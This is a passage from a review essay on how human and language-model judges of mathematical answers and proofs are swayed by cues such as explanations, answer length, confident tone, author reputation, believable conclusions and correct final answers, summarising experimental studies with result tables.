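| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The two best results are improvements of 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 25% and 13%. Neither restores the rejection rate that the judges had without an explanation. Two small Gemma models account for most of the larger gain. They improved by about 22 points each, while the other eight judges improved by about 2 on average. Both Gemma models also rejected about 15 points more of the right answers, so the instruction mostly made them stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

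The test of answering first was weak because the prompt told judges to output only a letter and the experimenters had set each model's reasoning to its lowest level, which left little or no room to work anything out. In a separate test, six judges with downloadable weights reasoned in writing before giving their verdicts. Plain explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 when they answered directly.

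JUPE is a visual task, so applying its results to proofs is an inference. Its judges had a picture to check the explanation against, whereas in a proof the explanation is itself being judged, and a marker who is persuaded by it may have followed a good argument. The closest parallel in a proof is commentary that makes a step sound natural without justifying it, such as a sentence after line 2 of the tidy argument saying that a square inherits its factors from its root. It is concerning that when the experimenters merged the explanation and the answer into one continuous response, as a proof does, ratings of wrong answers rose by 20 to 23 points instead of about 14.

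### Reasoning shown with written answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison on text, including mathematics. The model Qwen3-8B answered 470 of 500 school word problems correctly. Judges then decided whether each final answer was correct, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. They had to judge without reasoning first.

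When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it. It also rejected 112 right answers without the reasoning and only one with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) accepted 9 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 11 with it.

Thirty wrong answers are too few for a reliable d′, but the same model got 384 of 500 trivia questions wrong. The rates and d′ below come from the paper's figures for those questions, with the result for the answer alone before each arrow and the result with reasoning after it:

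| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily misleads weak judges, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. The first claim is well supported. For the second, they cite the strong judges' gains in accuracy, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 76% to 84%. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would have gained accuracy. Neither strong judge became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nor were they always stricter, because reasoning written by the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge more willing to accept answers.

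### A description beside a picture

Adding text can also shift people's judgments of mathematics. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2008) reports two experiments in which people saw a picture supporting Young's inequality, a true theorem that compares the area of a rectangle with two areas bounded by a curve. Some also saw a paragraph describing the picture. All participants rated how strongly the evidence supported the claim, from "no useful information" to "definitely true".

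In the first experiment, 19 of 28 mathematicians who saw the description chose "definitely true", compared with 9 of 28 who saw only the picture. Among undergraduates the figures were 13 of 34 and 2 of 24. In the second experiment, the picture-only group also saw arrows pointing to the important parts, to test whether the description only told people where to look. The description was still more persuasive (p = .016), in a sample of 24 mathematicians and 39 undergraduates.

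Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that mathematicians distrust arguments that rely on pictures, but less so when the same information also appears in words. If so, the readers were responding partly to the form of the argument. Unlike much of the human evidence on notation and style, this result comes partly from professional mathematicians.

However, it is much weaker evidence of error than JUPE. The description was accurate and the theorem is true, so the people it persuaded moved towards the right conclusion, whereas JUPE's explanations supported wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers intended their text to provide no deductive support, but it explains why one of the integrals equals a particular area in the picture. Readers who saw only the picture had to work that out themselves, and arrows wouldn't explain it. A fairer comparison with JUPE would add an equally fluent description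 to a misleading picture of a false claim.

### Whether judges prefer longer answers

An explanation also makes an answer longer, and judges could be responding to the length itself. JUPE is evidence against this, because generic text and borrowed reasoning made the answers longer without making judges more willing to accept them. Irrelevant text can even lower acceptance. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences, one of them about the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning for trivia answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right.

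Earlier studies did find a preference for length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured longer answers of comparable quality. It also reports that some reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. The reward models' scores are indirect evidence about people. People may have liked length itself, or the longer answers they saw may usually have been better, and the reward models learned that correlation.

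One way to separate length from content is to pad an answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. Five judges from 2024 and 2025 compared the two versions. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no preference scores 0:

| Judge | Preference for the padded version |
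|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores are compatible with no preference. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favor content that padding doesn't add. The test reveals little about the other three judges, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete version.

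A second method uses existing answers and compares a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias this way and does the same for informativeness. In its data on questions about images, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, accuracy dropped to just above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the reduced set, so most of the judges' apparent skill could have come from favoring the more informative answer, which was usually right in the original data.

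Newer judges may prefer longer answers less strongly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot answers. All had a verbosity bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. The paper warns against generalising, because it used one set of instructions and one measure of length. Its scores also aren't comparable with those for padded answers, so the difference could come from the method rather than progress.

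None of these studies of length varied a proof's length while keeping its validity fixed. Padding a proof would be safer than cutting it, since a cut can remove a step the proof needs. An experimenter could add a restatement after each line of both the tidy and the untidy argument and see whether judges accept both more often. The restatements would not justify line 2, so a judge who objects to missing steps would have no reason to prefer the longer version.

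## Confident tone and the standing of the author

A reader who can't tell whether a step follows can instead judge whether the writer seems knowledgeable. Tone is one cue. "Clearly" and "exactly as required" suggest that the writer knows the material, while "i think thats everything" suggests the opposite. Another cue is the author's standing, which a reader may infer from a name, a job or a journal.

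### Four arguments with and without a name

The most direct evidence on authorship comes from three online experiments that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009). Each participant read three arguments and used a slider to say how persuasive each one was, from 0% to 100%. For every argument, chance decided whether the participant also saw where it came from. Across the three experiments there were four arguments:

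- *Heuristic.* Somewhere in the decimal expansion of π there are a million sevens in a row, because the digits seem to behave like random ones. This came from a talk by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, who adds that it isn't a proof.
- *Visual.* A picture is the whole proof of a theorem about applying an increasing function over and over. It came from a book by J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated British mathematician.
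- *Induction.* A short formal proof, from an undergraduate textbook, puts an upper limit on the size of the nth prime.
- *Area.* A harder formal proof by George Pólya, another famous mathematician, compares the area under a curve with the area of a triangle.

The first experiment had 190 mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 second- and third-year undergraduates. The second had 71 mathematicians in the United States and replaced the proof by induction with Pólya's proof. The third had 214 mathematicians and used the original three arguments. The 95% margins below are approximate and were calculated from the published standard errors.

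| Argument | Readers | Rating without source | Rating with source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Mathematicians, first experiment | 35.8 | 45.9 | +10 (±9) |
| | Mathematicians, second | 27.8 | 40.0 | +12 (±14) |
| | Mathematicians, third | 24.2 | 35.8 | +12 (±8) |
| | Undergraduates | 46.1 | 50.8 | +5 (±9) |
| Visual | Mathematicians, first | 36.1 | 53.4 | +17 (±10) |
| | Mathematicians, second | 39.8 | 63.5 | +24 (±16) |
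| | Mathematicians, third | 36.2 | 47.6 | +11 (±9) |
| | Undergraduates | 40.8 | 34.3 | −7 (±9) |
| Induction | Mathematicians, first | 82.2 | 80.3 | −2 (±9) |
| | Mathematicians, third | 90.4 | 83.9 | −7 (±7) |
| | Undergraduates | 74.1 | 75.0 | +1 (±9) |
| Area | Mathematicians, second | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0 (±16) |

Among mathematicians, a famous name made both informal arguments more persuasive each time this was tested. In the first experiment, Littlewood's name raised ratings by about half a standard deviation. Naming the source made no detectable difference to the ratings of either formal proof. The results for undergraduates are less clear. Their ratings of the heuristic argument rose by an amount that could be due to chance, and their ratings of the picture, if anything, fell.

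The third experiment addressed the possibility that a famous name changed how participants interpreted the question without making the argument more convincing to them. Some participants' comments suggested that they had answered different questions. One gave the heuristic argument 2% and explained that a journal manuscript arguing this way would deserve rejection. Another gave it 80% and said it would be surprising if the claim were false. A famous name might have shifted people from judging whether the argument was rigorous enough to judging whether its conclusion was true.

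The new instructions asked how persuaded people were that the claim was true, "given the information, and only the information, that is contained in the argument". The names still added 11 or 12 points. This result looks the most like substitution, because the instructions ruled out using the author's reputation as evidence. It isn't conclusive, since the name appeared in the line introducing the argument and some people may have counted it as part of the information.

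### Whether a name only settles doubts

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos explain the pattern with a simple model in which a reader first assesses the argument. The source can then reduce any doubt that remains, but otherwise makes no difference. Mathematicians had doubts about the informal arguments but few about the proofs. The results fit this tie-breaking account of how judges use cues better than they fit weighting, in which a famous name would count in favor of every argument.

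The proofs had less room to gain than the heuristic argument. An average of 90 can't rise by 17 points, and an average of 80 could do so only if nearly everyone ended up close to 100%. But in both experiments that used the induction proof, the mathematicians' ratings were slightly lower when they saw the source. The pooled change was about −5 points with a margin of 6, so the top of the scale probably isn't hiding a large effect. A textbook is a weaker authority than Littlewood, though. Pólya's proof did have a famous name attached, but it had only 60 readers, and with a margin of 16 points, the name could have helped it as much as a name helped the heuristic argument.

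The bigger weakness is that nobody measured how uncertain the participants were. The model holds only if undergraduates were less uncertain about the picture than mathematicians, and the evidence for that is their comments. Of the 36 undergraduates who commented on the picture, 13 said that a picture isn't a proof, compared with only 2 of 35 mathematicians. Many of the 13 stressed that they had been taught this. Yet without the author's name, undergraduates rated the picture 41% on average and mathematicians rated it 36%, with about the same spread. The undergraduates' ratings don't look like those of people who had firmly ruled the picture out.

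The design of the Tom W. study would help test this. One group of readers could say how sure they are about each argument, and a separate group could rate the same arguments with and without the author's name. If the attribute substitution model is right, the names should change ratings most for the arguments the first group was least sure about.

None of the four arguments was a faulty proof, so the experiments didn't test whether a famous name makes mathematicians miss mistakes. The model predicts that it could, and Inglis and Mejía-Ramos expect authority to matter for formal proofs too when the proof is extremely hard or the reader is short of time.

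### A source known for beauty

In a later experiment, Inglis and Aberdein used a real proof and asked about several of its qualities separately. Their paper, *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, analysed responses from 194 mathematicians who read a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem guarantees that, for any finite set of points in the plane that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. Half the readers also saw that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection named after Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs.

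Readers rated how well various adjectives described the proof. Four of the adjectives, including "ingenious" and "striking", made up an aesthetic score from 4 to 20. Naming the book as the source raised that score among pure mathematicians from 10.55 to 12.69, a difference of 2.15 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 3.58). It made no detectable difference among applied mathematicians and statisticians, which Inglis and Aberdein attribute to the book being less well known outside pure mathematics.

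They call the effect social conformity, the tendency to match one's judgments to other people's. In a classic demonstration by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. The citation is a much gentler form of pressure. It might also have worked by making readers look again for what was clever about the proof, and a reader who finds it has learned something about the proof as well as its reputation.

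The source had no detectable effect on readers' ratings of the proof as "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous", which is the more useful result for judging validity. If a prestigious source improved readers' overall opinion of a proof, the ratings for rigour should have risen too. Readers may instead have credited the proof only with the quality the book is known for. However, the proof is short and easy to check, so the tie-breaking account would also predict no change in its ratings for rigour. A journal's name might have a different effect, because it suggests that a proof is correct.

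### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

Markers usually know something cruder about an author, namely whether the author is a student. In one set of interviews, nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States judged proofs that the interviewer attributed first to a colleague and then to a student. *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018) first analysed these interviews, focusing on how much the marks varied. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) later used them to study the mathematicians' reasons.

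The researchers wrote a complete and an incomplete proof of each of three statements. One statement was that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. The complete proofs had all the detail the researchers thought a first course on proof would require. The incomplete ones left out small parts of it, such as the definition of a new variable, but every mathematician could follow them.

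In the first phase, the interviewer presented the three incomplete proofs as a colleague's lecture material and asked each mathematician whether each proof was correct and good teaching. In the second phase, the interviewer attributed the same proofs to a student, added the complete versions, and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they were attributed to a colleague but were more critical when they were attributed to a student.

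One mathematician said she had read a colleague's proofs assuming they would be "correct and good", and would have suspected a mistake in a student's notes before suspecting the colleague. This could be attribute substitution, since she was using the author's standing to answer a question about the text and had partly made up her mind before reading it.

Five of the nine markers said that gaps were no great problem in a lecture, and some thought them useful because students then have to work out the missing step. In a student's work, a gap might mean that the student doesn't know the reason. These markers seem to have judged the lecturer's proof as an explanation and the student's as evidence of understanding. Who wrote a proof is relevant to whether it shows understanding, but not to whether it is valid.

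The marks varied with the purpose as well. One mathematician gave full marks to the incomplete version of the first proof but said it might bother her in homework. Another would have given full marks to both versions of the second proof, but only to the complete one if the course was teaching notation. A third said she might take about 10% off a correct proof that could be more elegant.

The design can't separate the effect of authorship from other possible causes of the change. Participants always saw the proofs as a colleague's work first, so they were reading them for a second time when they judged them as a student's. The task also changed from reviewing a lecture to grading. The complete versions appeared only in the student phase, where they made the gaps in the others obvious. And asking people again after telling them that the author has changed suggests that their answer should change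 too. Davies and colleagues summarise the 2018 analysis as finding that proofs often got full marks as an instructor's work and different scores as a student's. But in the procedure they describe, the interviewer asked for marks only in the student phase, so there are no numerical marks from the colleague phase for comparison.

The interviewer could control for order by giving half the mathematicians the student attribution first, and for purpose by asking the same question in both phases, such as whether every step follows.

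### When trusting an expert is reasonable

Mathematicians say openly that they rely on authority. Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, collect survey results on this and argue that the practice is often sensible. Of 118 mathematicians:

- 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because it is in an academic journal (12% disagreed).
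- 67% agreed that a journal's quality often increases their confidence in a proof (17% disagreed).
- 83% agreed that they are often very confident in a journal's proof because they trust its author (7% disagreed).

The defence of trusting authors is partly that checking proofs takes too long. By one estimate, a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups would run to more than 10,000 pages. Most mathematicians accept the result, though few have read the whole proof. Many also lack the expertise to follow proofs outside their own area. Weber and colleagues believe that most mathematicians would still expect even a trusted author to present an argument others can check, and would reject an eminent colleague's proof if somebody found a flaw in it.

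Reputation also changes how people check. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's 2008 study said that the author would influence how they read a proof. One said she would work hard to justify each step of a mathematician friend's proof, but was less inclined to work through something odd in a student's. Extra effort on an expert's proof could make the verdict more accurate, but the difference in effort also makes a student's unusual but valid argument more likely to be rejected.

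These are self-reports, and they vary with seniority. Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe research in which full professors said they relied less on journals and the mathematical community than doctoral students and postdocs did. Dreher and Heinze suggest that professors may have learned from refereeing how unreliable the process can be.

Trusting an author's standing is easiest to defend when the reader wants to know whether a theorem is true. An expert's assertion and publication in a journal are together good evidence that it is. They are weaker evidence that a particular argument proves the theorem, because experts sometimes give faulty proofs of true statements. If the reader is supposed to be checking the proof, trusting the expert can defeat the purpose of the check.

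Suppose that nine in ten of the proofs an author submits are valid, and that a referee finds no fault in 80% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, a proof is 96% likely to be valid if the referee finds no fault, and still 72% likely to be valid if the referee finds one. A referee who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept every proof from this author, even the ones that seem faulty. That referee is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for one who goes by the check alone.

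But the editor learns nothing from the first referee's verdict beyond the author's name, which the editor already knew. One in ten of the proofs this referee accepts is invalid, compared with about one in 25 for the referee who goes by the check. Readers who then trust a proof because it is in a journal are also relying on the author's name, while believing that somebody has checked the proof. A referee can avoid the dilemma by asking the author to explain the doubtful step, which does much less harm than rejecting a valid proof.

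In a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that they are often very confident in a submitted proof because they trust its author, and 41% disagreed. For peer review in other fields, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos cite evidence that authors' names and affiliations influence reviewers in psychology and economics, but also one trial in medicine that found no such influence.

An author's reputation is a good reason to read a proof seriously but a poor guide to whether the proof is right. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, was so strange that, according to Weber and colleagues, mathematicians might have dismissed it as a crank's if he hadn't had a record of strong results. They read it seriously because of his standing, and in 2018 two of those readers, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, argued that it had a serious gap.

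GPT-4o's choices shifted towards answers labelled as an expert's, which suggests that model judges also respond to an author's standing. A model grading student work usually has little reason to trust a name, because it has no information about that student's record.

### Sounding sure

When a reader knows nothing about the author, tone is the next best guide to what the author knows. Psychologists call relying on it the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though those probabilities were more extreme than the results justified. They seem to have taken confidence as a sign of knowledge.

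If people usually sound sure only when they know, tone has some cue validity, and it is sensible to guess that a confident writer is right. But a writer can easily sound sure without knowing. The tidy argument about multiples of 3 uses "clearly" for a statement that is true but irrelevant, and gives no reason for the step that fails.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to answer more or less assertively and asked annotators to flag errors. Annotators tended to see assertive answers as more accurate and missed more of their factual errors. The models wrote a new answer for each tone, so the content could have differed too. The models are now several generations old, but the finding is still of historical interest because developers were using similar ratings to train models at the time.

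For model judges, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), by Dongryeol Lee and colleagues, comes closer to a matched pair by comparing verdicts on answers with and without phrases that express certainty or doubt. The phrases swayed all the judges tested, including GPT-4o. The judges marked answers down for expressions of doubt, as the confidence heuristic would predict. But they weren't simply rewarding whichever answer sounded surest, because they also tended to mark answers down for expressions of certainty, though less severely. Answers with neither kind of phrase did best.

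Forcefulness also seemed to add little in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, where persuasive arguments swayed judges no more than plain explanations did. Cai and colleagues didn't test hedged explanations, so their experiment can't show whether sounding unsure would have made the judges stricter.

Judges are sometimes right to penalise a hedge. Someone who asks for a date gets more information from "1912" than from "possibly 1912", so a judge choosing the more helpful answer could reasonably prefer the first. If the judge is asked only whether 1912 is correct, the hedge should make no difference.

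In a proof, a hedge can be more useful to a marker than a confident phrase. In the untidy argument, "I think thats everything" comes right after the list of cases, and whether that list is complete is one of the things a marker most needs to check. The hedge can help a marker decide where to look, but a marker who takes off a mark because the writer sounded unsure is judging the writer. To tell these two responses apart, an experimenter could delete the hedge from the untidy argument and add it after the two cases in the version that leaves out 2, 5, 8 and so on. A judge who uses hedges as pointers should catch the missing cases more often and still accept the untidy argument. A judge who goes by tone would also reject the faulty version more often, but would reject more valid arguments too when their writers admit to a doubt.

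## A believable conclusion or a correct final answer

An argument's conclusion can also be a cue. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises and are short enough that nobody can dispute which ones are valid.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

Both of these arguments start from the same premises:

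> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first argument is valid, although its conclusion is hard to believe. If its premises are true, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, its premises would still be true, but its conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

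Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave arguments like these to 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Most of the students read them inside short passages written like news articles. They had to say whether the conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. The table shows the percentage of arguments they accepted. The last column weights each experiment by its number of students.

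| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They probably understood the question, because the third experiment's instructions stressed that they should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

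Forty-eight of the students thought aloud as they worked. On about 40% of the problems they mentioned the conclusion but neither premise, and then they accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On about a quarter of the problems they worked from the premises to the conclusion, and still accepted 54% of these arguments. Working from the premises therefore reduced the bias without removing it. Validity also had some influence when students mentioned only the conclusion. They rejected 98% of the unbelievable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises, but only 70% of those that did.

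### Whether belief changes the reasoning

The students accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but less than 20 points more often when they were believable. Under most theories of belief bias, differences like this meant that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, objected to measuring reasoning by subtracting acceptance rates. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same judge lowers c to −1, the rates become 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points although d′ hasn't changed. From three experiments in which people also rated their confidence, they concluded that belief bias is "simply a response bias effect", meaning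 that belief shifts the decision criterion but doesn't change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Other researchers reanalysed the data and argued that belief also affects accuracy. The 1983 results give this view some support. The combined rates give a d′ of about 0.6 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, so the difference remains even with the corrected measure. But these rates combine people of different ability, which can distort d′, and the experiments used only a few forms of syllogism.

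The best evidence is a meta-analysis by Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, which combined 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the data favoured no difference by a factor of about 7.

An average can show no difference when two groups differ in opposite directions. Trippas and colleagues looked again at 182 people who had also taken a short test of trick questions similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Those who solved at least one question had a d′ of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. For those who solved none, the figures were 0.55 and 0.49. Perhaps an unbelievable conclusion prompts more reflective people to check the argument, while others don't check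 or can't do it well. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes an earlier study that also found that believability affected accuracy among more able reasoners.

It is harder to say why belief makes people more willing to accept a conclusion. They might demand less evidence for a conclusion they believe, or they might demand the same evidence but find the argument stronger. In the standard model, these two explanations predict the same answers. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate them by showing one group only believable conclusions and another group only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief changed how strong arguments seemed, each group would set its cut-off for accepting an argument to suit the arguments it saw, and the bias would vanish. The bias was as large as when everyone saw both kinds, and their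 journal article, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), concludes that people demand less evidence for conclusions they believe. However, people may arrive with a cut-off they have learned from everyday arguments, in which case the bias would persist in separate groups under either explanation.

A believable conclusion makes most people more likely to accept an argument, whether or not it is valid, and has little effect on how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. On average, people don't judge by believability alone, since d′ stays well above zero when all the conclusions are believable. But the students who never mentioned a premise came close to that, so some individual verdicts may be substitutions even if the average judge does some checking.

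### Language models and syllogisms

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) is the classic comparison of people and language models. The researchers gave newly written syllogisms to people and to several older models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models were all more accurate when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. As in 1983, the main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

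Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. Each model judged 384 syllogisms twice, once by answering immediately and once after reasoning step by step. The table compares the percentage of arguments that two of the models accepted with the combined results from 1983:

| Argument | Students, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, after reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, after reasoning |
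|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 61 | 93 | 61 | 98 |
| Invalid, believable | 71 | 33 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The *content effect* is the average gain in accuracy when believability and validity agree. Across the ten models, it ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points when they answered immediately and from −1 to 15 points after reasoning. For the students in 1983, it works out to 47 points, though on different syllogisms.

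When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it seldom accepted invalid arguments but rejected 39% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, the reverse of the students' main error. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the model may have been reacting to premises such as "All canines are cats". Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that training data contains few valid arguments with false premises, because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises. If they are right, plausibility has high cue validity in that data.

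They also looked for the cause inside the models. To find a direction for plausibility, they subtracted a model's average internal activity when it called statements false from its average when it called them true. They found a direction for validity in the same way. The two directions were similar, and pushing a model's activity along the plausibility direction could flip its verdict on a syllogism. Models in which the directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects. When models reasoned step by step, the content effect was much smaller but the directions were about as similar, so reasoning seems to reduce the effect without separating the directions.

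Step-by-step reasoning helped much less against the plain explanations that Cai and colleagues tested than it did with syllogisms, perhaps because a syllogism is short enough for a model to check completely. If so, belief could still sway a strong model when it judges a proof it can't fully check.

A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, scored systems on both their accuracy and their content effect. Its 960 syllogisms were balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a large content effect in the small model Qwen3-4B, and got better results when the model translated each syllogism into logical notation for a theorem prover to check. The paper also warns that the competition's score can heavily penalise an accurate system for a small measured effect that may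 be noise. All of these models are much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, for which three-line syllogisms are probably too easy to reveal much bias.

### Judging a conclusion and drawing one

Belief might matter less when people have to work out a conclusion than when they have to judge one, because they have to start from the premises. A person judging a syllogism can react to the conclusion before reading the premises.

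Lampinen and colleagues also gave people and models sentences to complete, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The choices were that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true but doesn't follow, and that seas are smaller than puddles, which follows but is false. People and models mostly chose correctly, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But this task is much easier than judging a syllogism, which could explain the result. In an earlier study that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe, models chose the conclusion of a syllogism from a list and still favoured plausible conclusions, whether or not they followed.

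Trippas and colleagues compared how hard syllogisms are for people to judge with how hard it is to draw conclusions from them. The difficulty rankings were somewhat similar for valid syllogisms but not for invalid ones, so the two tasks probably involve different thinking. A fair test of the effect of belief would give two groups the same premises, then ask one group to judge a conclusion and the other to write its own.

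### Right answers and valid proofs

The answer to many mathematics problems is a number or a formula, and the marker often has the correct one. A correct final answer then plays the same role as a believable conclusion, except that the marker has a better reason to believe it. A correct answer still doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. For example, a pupil can reduce 16/64 to the correct answer, 1/4, by crossing out the two sixes.

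If the marker's own answer is right, a solution with a different final answer must contain a mistake. A matching answer only makes valid reasoning more likely, by an amount that depends on who wrote the solution.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *The Open Proof Corpus*, which contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, all former competitors at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one had overlooked an error.

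Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems with a final answer, kept only the solutions that reached the right one, and had the judges check the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found the right answer about equally often. But also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8%, and lowered o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Depending on whether these drops are percentages or percentage points, roughly nine in ten of Gemini's right answers had a valid proof, compared with six or seven in ten of o3's.

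A marker who passed every solution with the right answer would therefore be wrong on about one in ten of those from Gemini and at least three in ten of those from o3. The error rate for one model would be a poor estimate of the rate for the other, and the marker could not see this difference from their nearly equal final-answer scores.

### Whether judges forgive a bad step

The gap between answers and proofs shows how often a correct final answer would mislead a judge who relied on it, but not whether judges do rely on it, because nobody varied the final answer while keeping the faulty step the same. Belief bias makes it likely that some human markers do, but experienced markers who expect to grade the working may be less susceptible than students judging syllogisms.

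The corpus provides only indirect evidence about model judges. On 292 of its proofs, GPT-5 (August 2025) agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the agreement between two humans. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) agreed 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof. Giving eight judges the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. This doesn't rule out reliance on the answer, since accuracy can stay the same while a judge accepts more of both the valid and the invalid proofs.

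Four models judged their own and one another's proofs, and three of them were least accurate when judging their own. For example, o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 92% of o3's proofs, so they weren't unusually hard to judge. Belief bias is one possible explanation, since a model will tend to find its own conclusions plausible. Another is that a model that makes a faulty step will also miss it when checking the proof.

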